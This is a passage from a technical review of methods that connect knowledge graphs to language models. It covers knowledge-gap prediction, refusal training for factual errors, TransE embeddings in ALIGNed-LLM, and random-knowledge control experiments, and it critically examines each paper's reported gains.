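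Sahu and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on other triples from the same graph. Across three small open models and five graphs, average accuracy rose from 49.6% before fine-tuning to 62.1% after fine-tuning on random facts and 69.0% after fine-tuning on chosen facts. Random facts did better than chosen facts in three of the 15 combinations of model and graph.

The later paper reports the same results for two of the three models and adds a comparison with facts chosen by a network that ignores links. Average accuracy was 60.5% with random facts, 65.6% with the network that ignores links and 67.7% with the graph network. Choosing facts raised accuracy by about seven points, but only two of those came from using the graph. The graph network was only moderately good at finding gaps. Before fine-tuning, the language models rejected 61.2% of the facts it chose for training, compared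 with 54.4% of the random ones.

These gains may not reflect new knowledge. The test statements came from the graphs, and neither paper describes adding false ones, so a model that always answered "True" would score 100%. Sahu and colleagues also excluded from the test any entity that appeared in the fine-tuning facts. Training on facts about some entities is unlikely to teach a model facts about others, but it could easily make the model more likely to answer "True". Training on more statements that the model had previously rejected might strengthen this tendency, which would explain why chosen facts did better than random ones. Fine-tuning may instead have helped the models use facts they already stored. Adding an equal number of false statements to the test would show whether the models had merely become more likely to answer "True".

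Sahu and colleagues also tried using the predictions to guide retrieval. For each multi-hop question, a program followed links outward from an entity in the question, favouring entities with low predicted knowledgeability and links that resembled the question in meaning. GPT-3.5 then answered from the triples the program found. Accuracy was higher than with a search guided by meaning alone in all ten tests, though each test had only 500 questions. The largest gain was 3.3 points, and seven of the gains were one point or less.

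It isn't clear that knowledge gaps explain even these gains. GPT-3.5 had instructions to use only the retrieved triples, so its existing knowledge should not have mattered, though it may have used that knowledge anyway. Avoiding well-known entities may instead have helped by keeping the search away from heavily linked ones, such as countries, which lead to many irrelevant facts. In their earlier paper, Sahu and colleagues found that entities with more links tended to have higher knowledgeability.

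### Refusal and errors about familiar subjects

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that training a model to refuse works much better for some errors than for others. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences built from Wikidata triples, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

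If a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, for example, this is probably an associated error, because text about Obama often mentions Chicago. If a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston gives Portland as her birthplace, the answer hardly depends on her name.

Unassociated errors were much easier to detect from the model's internal states than associated ones. A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B's final hidden state distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 93%, compared with 69% for associated errors. Two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, did no better than chance on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. Part of the difference arises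 because they defined associated errors in a way that makes them resemble correct answers. But they found the same pattern when they altered parts of the model they had not used to assign the labels.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. On new examples, the model refused 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors and 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of even the questions that had produced that type of error.

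A predictor like PEEK is also likely to miss associated errors if it relies on how familiar a subject is. These errors made up 14% of Llama-3-8B's answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of its answers about the least popular ones.

### Answers that a model fails to produce

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though the right one can be decoded from their internal states. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight open models 500 factual questions each and examined the cases in which a model did not choose the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer. They tried to read that token from the model's middle layers and counted it as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

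A classifier trained to read the right token from the model's layers did so in 27–31% of failures, depending on the model. A control classifier trained on random labels did so in 10–15%, about the same as guessing among nine options. Two other methods of reading the layers gave rates between 23% and 43%. But all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures, so how many answers seem to be present depends heavily on the method.

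Ruscio and Thompson also altered the model's final state to give the right token as much support as it typically had in successful answers. The right token then ranked first in 83–92% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30–38%. This edit cannot be used to correct errors in practice because it requires knowing the right answer.

Comparing different formats of the same question gives better evidence that some gaps are only apparent. For each model, the researchers found 18 to 45 cases in which one format produced the right answer and another did not. Copying part of the model's internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a different question. A probe that used only the unsuccessful format would have counted these facts as unknown.

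Letting a model reason before it answers may be enough to correct some of these failures. Calderon and colleagues tested reasoning models on facts that the models stored but could not reliably recall. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of these facts, compared with at most 20% of the facts that the models had not stored.

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest, including on questions that reverse the order in which a fact usually appears. For example, the reversed form of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about stored facts and 74% of reversed ones. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine percentage points to two.

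Davidson and colleagues found no comparable benefit when they increased the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. The difference may be due to their questions, which were about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Thinking about related facts does little to help a model recall an exact number.

### Recognising a fact and generating it

Most of PEEK's tests and all of the homophily scores rely on asking whether a statement is true, which is usually easier than producing the missing fact. Davidson and colleagues used 150 invented facts, each written in ten ways, and tested both abilities throughout training. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right ones. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.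 A model can therefore pass a true-or-false test on a fact that it cannot yet state or can no longer state.

Recognition also depends on which false alternatives the test includes. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a particular position in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly US singles chart, in a given week. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that position in a neighbouring week than if the researchers had picked it at random from the top ten. Sharma and colleagues made false statements by replacing the object of a triple with a random entity, a method that may therefore produce tests that are too easy.

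A yes/no probe can therefore greatly overstate what a model can say. GPT 5.4, for example, recognised the right basketball score much more often than it produced it. For at least 30% of games, such a probe would count the score as known although the model did not produce it when asked. Training PEEK on answers that the model writes itself would reduce this problem, but someone would have to grade those answers.

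## ALIGNed-LLM: feeding graph embeddings into a model

ALIGNed-LLM, by Nishat and colleagues, trains the language model to use graph embeddings, whereas PEEK leaves the model unchanged. TransE learns the embeddings from the graph's links alone, without using the entities' names.

### TransE: relations as steps between points

TransE treats each entity as a point and each relation as a step from one point to another. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, adjust the points and steps until every true triple roughly satisfies

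h + r ≈ t

Here h, r and t are the vectors (lists of numbers) for the subject (head), the relation and the object (tail).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose Santiago is at (1, 2) and the step for "capital of" is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3), so Chile should be close to that point. If Peru is at (6, 4), then Lima should be close to (3, 3), because the same step leads from there to Peru.

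Training starts from random positions. For each true triple, the program makes a false one by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity, such as (Santiago, capital of, Peru). It then tries to reduce this loss:

L = Σ max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

The function d measures distance, h′ and t′ belong to the false triple, and γ is a margin. The loss for a pair of triples is zero when the false triple's distance is at least γ greater than the true triple's.

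Suppose that early in training Chile is at (4, 4) and Peru at (5, 4), while Santiago and "capital of" have the values above. If distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate, the true triple misses by 1 and the false one by 2. With a margin of 2 the loss is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so training moves Chile towards (4, 3) and Peru away from it. Once Chile is at (4, 3) and Peru at (6, 4), the false triple misses by 3 and the loss is zero. (Bordes and colleagues also keep every entity's vector at length 1, which stops training from reducing the loss simply by making the numbers larger. The example ignores this.)

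TransE has a known weakness with relations that link one head to many tails. A step from the head leads to a single point, so TransE must place all those tails close together. When Bordes and colleagues tested it on a set of facts from Freebase, TransE ranked the correct tail among the top ten candidates 66.7% of the time when many heads shared one tail, but only 19.7% of the time when one head had many tails. Both patterns are common in company ownership, since a company can have several shareholders and an investor can hold shares in many companies.

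### One question through the system

The question "What is the capital of Peru?" fits one of the templates that Nishat and colleagues wrote for YAGO. The program receives the question with its entity, Peru, and looks up Peru's vector in a table of TransE embeddings. The vectors have 512 numbers for Wikidata and 1,024 for YAGO and the company graph.

A language model can't take this vector as it stands, because it represents each token by a list of a different length, with its own internal arrangement. The projection layer converts one into the other. The simpler version is linear:

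H_e = W · X_e + b

X_e is the entity's TransE vector, W is a grid of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and H_e is the result. For example, Peru's vector might be (6, 4), and a toy language model might use three numbers per token. If the rows of W are (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), and b is (0, −1, 0), then H_e is (3, 3, 1).

The multilayer version, which the researchers call "complex", repeats this calculation several times and applies a function called GELU after each round:

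f_k(X) = GELU(W_k · X + b_k)

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. A linear layer can rotate, stretch and shift the arrangement of entities. A multilayer projection can also bend it, which lets it separate entities that a linear layer would have to keep together. If the graph embeddings already fit the language model's input, the system can skip the projection.

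The program then joins the projected vector to the vectors for the question's tokens, H_q:

H = [H_q : H_e]

The language model processes the extra vector as though it were one more token. It generates the answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on H and on the tokens it has already produced:

P(X_a | H) = Π P(x_l | x_1 … x_(l−1), H)

X_a is the whole answer and x_l is its l-th token. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, "Lima".

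TransE could answer this question without a language model. Subtracting the "capital of" vector from Peru's vector gives (6, 4) − (3, 1) = (3, 3), and the nearest entity is Lima. ALIGNed-LLM, however, gives the language model only Peru's vector, without the vectors for "capital of" and Lima or a list matching names to vectors. The model must either learn these connections during training or recall the capital from its parametric knowledge.

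### Two training stages, as in LLaVA

The design comes from LLaVA, a system that lets a language model answer questions about images. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) took an existing image encoder, which turns a picture into a set of vectors, and added a linear layer to convert those vectors into the language model's input format. In the first stage, they trained only the linear layer, on 595,000 images with captions. In the second, they trained both the layer and the language model on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. According to *StableLLaVA* (2023), LLaVA-1.5 later replaced the linear layer with a two-layer network. ALIGNed-LLM uses a similar multilayer projection.

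Nishat and colleagues replace the image encoder with the TransE table, which stays fixed throughout training. Their first stage trains only the projection layer, using a prompt that contains the entity but no question. They don't specify what response the model has to learn in this stage. In LLaVA it is the image's caption, but an entity has no single equivalent. The second stage adds the question and trains the projection layer together with part of the language model. They describe that part in one place as the output layer and in another as small added matrices (low-rank tuning).

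The analogy with images has limits. An image encoder can process a picture it has never seen, but the TransE table has no row for an entity outside its graph. LLaVA also gives the language model many vectors per image, while ALIGNed-LLM supplies one per question. The meaning of that vector depends on where TransE placed all the other entities, whereas what an image shows is largely visible in the image.

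### BetaCorp and Beta Corp Spa

Nishat and colleagues expect the main benefit to be that a model will stop confusing entities with similar names. Their example is the central-bank case, in which the bank's name is disguised as MyBank. A company controls another if it directly owns more than 50% of it, or if it controls a group of companies that together own more than 50%. The ultimate controller is the company that no other company controls.

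AlphaCorp owns about 40% of MyBank. It also controls Alpha2Corp, which owns 11%, and Beta Corp Spa, which owns 24.5%, so it controls 75.5% of MyBank. BetaCorp owns the other 24.5% and controls AlphaCorp, so BetaCorp is the ultimate controller. The fine-tuned model confused BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa, so it treated BetaCorp as a company that AlphaCorp controls and named AlphaCorp as the answer. ALIGNed-LLM distinguished the two companies and correctly named BetaCorp, with control of 100% of MyBank.

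It isn't obvious how the graph embedding would produce this improvement. The question is about MyBank, so the model receives MyBank's vector but not those of the two companies with similar names, which appear only in the answer and the reasoning. An embedding should help more directly when the ambiguous name is in the question. The researchers mention "Berlin", which can be a place or a person's name, and the vector for the city would make clear that the question means the place.

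TransE may also place the two companies close together, because both own shares in MyBank and the same "owns" step has to lead from each of them to the same point. The effect is stronger if the graph records indirect as well as direct control. BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp, which controls Beta Corp Spa, so BetaCorp also controls Beta Corp Spa. Starting from BetaCorp, one "controls" step and two such steps would have to end at the same point, which is possible only if the step is close to zero. All three companies would then have similar vectors, though their other links could still separate them somewhat.

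This is a single example, and the researchers do not report separate results for questions about ultimate control or for companies with similar names.

### Results on four sets of questions

Nishat and colleagues tested three open models: TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on questions and answers written as ordinary text and trained another as ALIGNed-LLM. The models date from 2023 or 2024 and are weak by current standards.

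Two sets of questions came directly from triples in Wikidata and YAGO, and a third was Mintaka. For the fourth, the researchers used part of the central bank's company graph, replacing the real names with invented ones. They wrote templates for seven relationships, including ownership, control and having a role in a company. The answers are names ("Who owns Y?"), numbers, or true or false ("Does X control Y?"). This is the cleanest of the four tests because the names are invented, so a model can't have learned the answers from its original training text.

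The table gives exact match in percent, first for the fine-tuned baseline and then for ALIGNed-LLM.

| Questions | Number in test | TinyLlama-1.1B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 633 | 53.9 → 65.2 | 22.1 → 60.5 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| YAGO | 11,298 | 25.3 → 30.1 | 0.0 → 13.4 | 29.6 → 31.3 |
| Company ownership | 13,008 | 76.6 → 90.1 | 38.0 → 48.8 | 64.8 → 71.3 |
| Mintaka | 3,702 | 38.9 → 40.2 | 55.2 → 56.8 | 57.6 → 63.0 |

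ALIGNed-LLM did better in all 12 comparisons, with gains ranging from 0.7 to 38.4 percentage points. Apart from TinyLlama's gain on Wikidata, the two largest gains on the public question sets were Mistral's.

Mistral's baseline on YAGO is almost certainly broken. It got none of 11,298 questions exactly right, although the templates include "What is the gender of {x}?", which a model could often answer correctly by always giving the same word. TinyLlama, with about a seventh as many weights, scored 25.3% after the same kind of fine-tuning. Mistral may have answered in the wrong format, or the training may have damaged it; the researchers used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, for every model. Mistral's gain from 0.0% to 13.4% mostly measures recovery from that failure, and Mistral with the graph still scored well below TinyLlama without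 it. Mistral's Wikidata baseline of 22.1% looks suspicious for the same reason. No scores from before fine-tuning are available to help diagnose the problem.

Vicuna's gain on Wikidata is too small to mean much. The rise from 65.7% to 66.4% amounts to about four more correct answers out of 633, and each score has a margin of error of almost four percentage points.

The best result, TinyLlama's 90.1% on company ownership, is the only one of the 12 that uses a linear projection layer. With the multilayer version, TinyLlama scored 84.8%, which would reduce its gain from 13.5 points to 8.2. Nishat and colleagues suggest that the linear layer suits the company graph because that graph is sparser than the others. They don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose between the layers, so they may have picked whichever did better on the test itself. The length of the TransE vectors mattered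 much less. Doubling it from 512 to 1,024 numbers raised exact match by only 0.6 points in the multilayer version.

TinyLlama also beat the much larger Vicuna on company ownership, with and without the graph. Larger models usually do better at this kind of task, so the result suggests the training settings suited some models better than others. If so, better settings for the baselines could have reduced some of the gains.

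### Significance tests on four numbers

Nishat and colleagues report a significant difference between ALIGNed-LLM and the baselines in 22 of 24 statistical tests. These were paired t-tests, which compare the average of a set of differences with how much those differences vary. The researchers seem to have used four overall scores for each model, although results on individual questions would be the natural choice.

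Half of the tests use BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. BLEU-1 compares single words, BLEU-2 also compares pairs, and BLEU-4 includes sequences of up to four words. On the Wikidata questions, Vicuna's four BLEU scores rose by 1.5, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.8 points. A t-test on only these four numbers gives a t-statistic of 15.6, which matches the published value except for its sign. The other half of the tests use four versions of ROUGE, a similar measure.

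The four scores are calculated from the same answers, so they aren't independent evidence. The test only checks whether the scores rose by similar amounts, which scores that overlap this heavily usually do. As a result, Vicuna's improvement on Wikidata counts as highly significant, although it answered only about four more questions exactly. On company ownership, Vicuna answered about 850 more questions correctly but failed the BLEU test, because its four gains ranged from −1.4 to 17.9 points.

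For TinyLlama on company ownership, the published t-values match the run that scored 84.8%, not the headline run that scored 90.1%. A more suitable test would compare the number of questions that only the baseline got right with the number that only ALIGNed-LLM got right, and check whether chance could explain the difference. With more than 13,000 questions, the company-ownership gains would very probably pass. Doubt about what caused these gains is more important than doubt about their statistical significance.

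### One company name in too many answers

Nishat and colleagues checked 200 answers about company ownership from the baseline, a fine-tuned TinyLlama, and 200 from ALIGNed-LLM to see what kinds of mistakes the models made. The most common mistake was to give a name that occurs very often in the data. The company "Orsini Spa" appeared in 37.5% of the baseline's answers and 15% of ALIGNed-LLM's. A second common name appeared in 14.5% of the baseline's answers and 3% of ALIGNed-LLM's, and a third appeared in 3% of both. Each of the three names occurs about 10,000 times in the questions and answers.

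These percentages appear to cover only wrong answers, since the error categories for each model add up to about 100%. The baseline got 23.4% of all questions wrong, so wrong answers containing "Orsini Spa" made up roughly 9% of all its answers. For ALIGNed-LLM the figure would be about 1.5%, or a little over 2% if the sample came from the multilayer run. This one name could therefore account for around half of the main reported gain.

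The pattern resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common answer displaces a rare one. Orsini Spa is often the answer to questions about who has a role in a company, so a model that doesn't know the answer can do fairly well by guessing it. A graph embedding could plausibly reduce these guesses. TransE gives similar vectors to companies with similar links, so if a company's vector is far from those of the companies linked to Orsini Spa, that would be a sign that the answer is someone else.

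However, the error analysis gives little support to the claim about similar names. The closest category, "similar company type", made up 2% of the errors for both models, and in the examples the wrong and right names share only an ending such as "Group". Confusion between names like BetaCorp and Beta Corp Spa was apparently rare to begin with, so removing it could not have produced a gain of 13.5 points.

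True-or-false questions improved less than questions that ask for a name. They accounted for 28% of the baseline's errors and 43% of ALIGNed-LLM's. Errors on them fell from about 6.6% to 4.3% of all questions, or hardly at all if the sample came from the multilayer run. The model may not have learned to extract a company's links from its vector, but the smaller improvement may also arise because checking a proposed owner requires information about two companies, and the system supplies a vector for only one.

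### The entity comes with the question

Every test question came with the correct entity attached. In practice, a system has to identify the entity from the question's wording, and several entities often share a name. In Wikidata, for example, "Barack Obama" is the label of both the former president and a painting of him.

*GETT-QA* (Banerjee, Nair and colleagues, 2023), which Nishat and colleagues cite as the source of their Wikidata questions, measured how often a simple search for an entity's name ranked the right entity first. The search succeeded for 82% of the questions in SimpleQuestions, where names appear almost exactly as in Wikidata, and for 60% in LC-QuAD 2.0, where people had shortened or misspelled many of the names. If ALIGNed-LLM had to rely on such a search, it would often receive the wrong entity's vector and might then do worse than a model that received only the question.

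Banerjee and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that graph embeddings can separate entities with similar names. They trained a small language model to turn each question into a database query and to write the first ten numbers of the TransE vector for each entity in the query. A program compared these numbers with the real vectors of candidates with similar names. The proportion of correct results on LC-QuAD 2.0 rose from 32.7% to 40.3%. On SimpleQuestions, where names were rarely ambiguous, the main score rose by less than one point. Their system used the embedding to choose the entity, a step that ALIGNed-LLM's experiments skip.

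Supplying one entity also limits the kinds of question the system can handle. Many questions in Mintaka compare two things or require several links, and a vector for one entity covers only part of what the model needs to answer them. This may be why the two smaller models gained only 1.3 and 1.6 points on Mintaka, though Vicuna gained 5.4.

### Did TransE see the test facts?

Nishat and colleagues chose fine-tuned baselines so that both versions of each model would have the same knowledge. This holds only if TransE learned from the same facts as the baseline. They say they trained TransE on the reference graph for each set of questions, but they do not say that they withheld the triples behind the test questions.

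For Wikidata, TransE had almost certainly been trained on any test fact that was in its graph. The researchers used ready-made embeddings of Wikidata5M, a part of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities. The standard split published by DeepGraphLearning has 20,614,279 triples for training and holds out 10,296, or 0.05%. On average, fewer than one of the facts behind the 633 test questions would be missing from the training data, unless someone removed those facts. For YAGO and the company graph, the researchers trained TransE themselves and report a score for how well it ranks candidate answers, which usually means holding out some triples. Nothing indicates that these were the triples behind the test questions.

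In a system for looking up facts, the embeddings can reasonably contain the answers, since supplying them is the reason to use a graph. But the baseline never received the test facts in any form. If TransE was trained on those facts, the model with embeddings had the answers in coded form, and any method that supplied the relevant facts might also beat the baseline. Otherwise, the gains would be more impressive, because the embeddings would have helped the model infer links missing from the graph.

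The obvious baseline is to write the relevant triples into the prompt as text. Nishat and colleagues argue that this loses the graph's structure, can bring in irrelevant facts and may fail when the triples conflict with what the model learned in training. They did not test this baseline or any other form of retrieval. Their method does have one clear advantage, since a single vector takes up much less of the model's input than a list of triples.

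ALIGNed-LLM also received more training than the baseline. Its projection layer was first trained for 50 passes through the data for YAGO and company ownership, and 100 for Wikidata and Mintaka. Both versions then had one pass of fine-tuning, which was the baseline's only training. If the first stage used the answers to the training questions, ALIGNed-LLM had many more chances to learn which answers were common for which entities. Repeating the same training with random vectors in place of the graph embeddings would separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the extra training.

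### Updating a fact

In their conclusion, Nishat and colleagues write that ALIGNed-LLM makes knowledge easy to update because only the embeddings need to change, but they did not test this. Suppose BetaCorp sells AlphaCorp to GammaCorp. Changing the triple in the graph is simple, but several obstacles remain before the model can answer correctly about MyBank.

First, new embeddings may not fit the old projection layer. TransE depends only on how the points lie relative to one another, so a rotated copy of its map works equally well. Rotating the example by 90 degrees moves Santiago from (1, 2) to (−2, 1), "capital of" from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and Chile from (4, 3) to (−3, 4). Santiago plus "capital of" still equals Chile, but a projection layer trained on the old positions would produce the wrong output for all three.

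This problem can occur in practice. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven kinds of graph embedding, including TransE, with five different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). Overall scores barely changed between seeds, but the embeddings did, and entities often had different nearest neighbours. Rotating a set of embeddings leaves each entity's neighbours the same, so rotating one set to match another could not fully correct these differences. Changing just one source of randomness, such as the starting positions or the order of the triples, caused about as much instability as changing all of them.

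Developers could avoid a full retraining by starting from the old vectors and adjusting only a few. Bordes and colleagues did something similar when they trained TransE on 40 new relations while keeping every entity's vector fixed. With ten examples of each relation, the correct entity was among the top ten candidates 18% of the time. Changing a company's owner differs because it requires moving the company's vector, and perhaps those of its subsidiaries, without disturbing the others.

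A second obstacle is that the second training stage changes some of the language model's weights using questions and answers based on the old graph, so the model learns the old answers too. Even with a new vector for MyBank, it could still tend to name BetaCorp. Davidson and colleagues' models still accepted an old fact after learning its replacement, which suggests that such tendencies can persist.

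The third obstacle is that if GammaCorp did not appear in the training questions, the model has had no chance to learn which vectors should lead to that name. MyBank's new vector might reflect the change of ownership perfectly, but neither it nor the rest of the input would contain the word "GammaCorp". Updating only the embeddings is therefore much more likely to work when the new answer is a company the model has already learned to name.

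Testing on facts held out of training can reveal this kind of failure. In *Prometheus Mind* (2026), a jointly trained injector was right on every training fact and on none of the held-out ones. Not every method that feeds vectors into a model has to fail this way. *KoRe* (Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano, 2026) built its vectors from the text of names and relations and reached 28.1% on entities absent from training, compared with 33.9% for triples written out as text.

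## Whether the injected graph knowledge causes the gains

Adding a graph to a language model usually also adds trainable weights and extra training, either of which could raise the score even if the graph's facts had no effect. Researchers can separate these causes by retraining the model with random knowledge in place of the correct knowledge and keeping everything else the same. For ALIGNed-LLM, a question about MyBank would come with an unrelated company's vector in both training and testing. If the score stayed the same, the facts about MyBank would not have caused the gain.

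Testing whether the graph knowledge causes the gains requires training the model again. Swapping the knowledge in a finished model shows only whether that model relies on it, and a model trained without it might have done just as well.

### Random knowledge in older models

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran this control on five methods and 12 datasets in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*. The methods (ERNIE, KnowBERT, K-BERT, LUKE and KeBioLM) extend BERT, RoBERTa or closely related language models from 2018 and 2019, which developers mostly use to label text, not to write answers. K-BERT inserts triples into the sentence as text. The other four add embeddings of the entities the sentence mentions. ERNIE's embeddings are TransE vectors trained on Wikidata.

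The table gives F1, which combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. The last two columns are averages of five training runs.

| Method and task | No graph | Correct knowledge | Random knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 |
| KeBioLM, finding names of diseases | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 |
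| ERNIE, classifying entities (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 |
| ERNIE, classifying relations (TACRED) | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 |
| ERNIE, classifying relations (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 |

Correct knowledge beat random knowledge by more than one point on only one dataset, FewRel. Random numbers did almost as well as correct or random knowledge, giving ERNIE an F1 of 75.07 on Open Entity. Some scores labeled as random knowledge in the noise tables appear elsewhere as correct knowledge, but the scores are so close that the mix-up hardly matters. Fu and colleagues swapped the knowledge in an already trained ERNIE model, and more than 99.6% of its answers on TACRED stayed the same.

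The scores without a graph come from earlier papers, so different training settings may explain part of the apparent gain from adding one. Fu and colleagues suggest that injected knowledge also acts like noise, which can stop a model from memorising its training examples. In ERNIE, correct knowledge, random knowledge and noise all narrowed the gap between the model's loss on training data and on new data.

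FewRel tests whether a model can identify the relation between two entities in a sentence. ERNIE receives the TransE vectors of both entities, and the difference between those vectors is roughly the vector of the relation, so the input may contain the answer. Fu and colleagues distrust ERNIE's result on FewRel for this reason. The result is encouraging for a system meant to look up facts, because it suggests that a model can read a fact from TransE vectors when it is given both entities in the triple, although ALIGNed-LLM supplies only one.

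As a remedy, Fu and colleagues propose injecting less knowledge. Instead of many facts about an entity, they added one short description of its type, such as "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal". On FewRel, the model then scored 3.9 points higher with correct descriptions than with random ones. The gap on TACRED was 5.5 points, but the scores with random descriptions varied too much between runs for this to be strong evidence.

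These results are weak evidence about models that answer factual questions. SQuAD's passages contain the answers, and finding the name of a disease in a sentence requires few outside facts, so correct knowledge could help only a little. By contrast, a question about who controls MyBank doesn't contain the answer. ALIGNed-LLM also uses decoder models, which write text one token at a time and are much larger than BERT. Fu and colleagues tested such a model only once, when they gave ChatGPT 50 sentences. It classified 46 correctly with the short descriptions and 44 without them.

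### Random vectors in Llama 2

In *KnowLA*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried random vectors in a decoder model, Llama 2. They added TransE vectors for the entities in a question after the model's last layer, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a low-rank method that leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of multiple-choice questions. ConceptNet is a graph of everyday concepts.

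| Version | CommonsenseQA | SIQA | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 56.92 | 52.61 | 28.93 |
| Larger LoRA alone | 57.90 | 53.17 | 28.79 |
| LoRA with random vectors | 57.49 | 52.61 | 29.26 |
| LoRA with ConceptNet vectors | 58.39 | 53.22 | 30.19 |

The ConceptNet vectors did better than random ones by less than one point on each of the three sets. The CommonsenseQA percentages fit a test of 1,221 questions, so the difference there is 11 questions. The larger LoRA, with about as many trainable weights as the version with graph vectors, came within half a point of that version on CommonsenseQA and almost matched it on SIQA.

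If each entity keeps the same random vector throughout, the model can use that vector to identify the entity and learn which answers go with it. This control therefore tests whether the graph's links add anything beyond the identity of the entity. Luo and colleagues found that their method sometimes corrected answers about facts missing from the graph. They think the vectors help the model recall what it already knows. If so, the graph's facts would not be the direct cause of those corrections.

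### KaLM's response

In *KaLM*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024) cite the random-knowledge results as evidence that training on triples written as text fails to connect new facts with what a model already knows. They propose training the model's internal representations directly. The model produces one embedding for the description of a subject and relation, such as "Santiago, capital of", and another for the description of the object, Chile. Training draws these two together and pushes the first away from wrong objects such as Peru:

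L = −log [ e^((s(hr,t) − γ)/τ) / ( e^((s(hr,t) − γ)/τ) + Σ e^(s(hr,t′)/τ) ) ]

In this loss, s is the similarity between two embeddings, hr is the subject with its relation, t is the right object and t′ is a wrong one. The margin γ makes the task harder by reducing the right pair's score, and τ controls how strongly the loss penalises wrong objects that score highly. Training also includes completing triples in words, so that the model keeps its ability to write. After training, the model answers from its weights, without the graph as input.

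On WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, this training raised how often Llama-2-7B ranked the right entity in its top ten from 2% to 85.1%. Much of that rise probably comes from the model learning to produce useful embeddings, which its original training did not teach. Accuracy at naming the missing object of a triple rose by an average of 14.1% across Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Yu and colleagues varied the training objectives, the parts of the model they trained and the length of training, but not the correctness of the triples. KaLM is meant to address the random-knowledge problem, but it has therefore not been compared with a model trained on scrambled triples. If such a model improved as much at naming objects, the improvement would come from learning the format of the task rather than the facts.

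### A graph token that hardly changes

*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on decoder models. It studies G-Retriever, which selects a small graph for each question and gives it to the language model both as a text list of nodes and links and as a single vector. A graph neural network and a projection layer compute this vector from the same graph. The vector is a kind of soft prompt, an input made of learned numbers instead of words.

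The researchers replaced the vector with one from another graph, without retraining. Separately, they trained a version that used the same vector for every question, independent of any graph. They also removed the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Llama-2-7B.

| Version | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Retriever | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
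| Vector from another graph | 84.48 | 80.25 | 69.78 |
| Retrained with a constant vector | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |
| Graph text removed | 66.43 | 30.20 | 41.34 |

The constant vector did at least as well as the graph vector on all three sets. Rerunning the same trained model could change the WebQSP score by about one point, so the small differences between the first three rows mean little. Almost all the useful information from the graph came through the text.

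The reason is that G-Retriever's vectors were nearly identical for every question. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was between 0.985 and 0.998. Before the projection layer it was 0.42 to 0.69, so the graph network had distinguished the graphs and the projection layer had removed most of the differences. Yet replacing the vector with zeros lowered accuracy by 60 to 82 points. The model relied on the vector as a general instruction but made no measurable use of its information about a particular graph.

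ALIGNed-LLM might not have this problem, because it receives no triples as text. G-Retriever does, so preserving the same facts in the vector does little to reduce its training loss. G-Retriever's projection layer also uses a sigmoid function, which compresses large differences. When Di Francesco and colleagues replaced it with GELU, which ALIGNed-LLM uses in its multilayer projection, the vectors varied more, but accuracy on ExplaGraphs fell to 73.29%.

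They then trained the graph network separately and gave the general instruction its own vector. This produced varied graph vectors and kept accuracy competitive in most cases. But some vectors mainly reflected the question or a likely answer, and others contained graph facts that the language model did not use.

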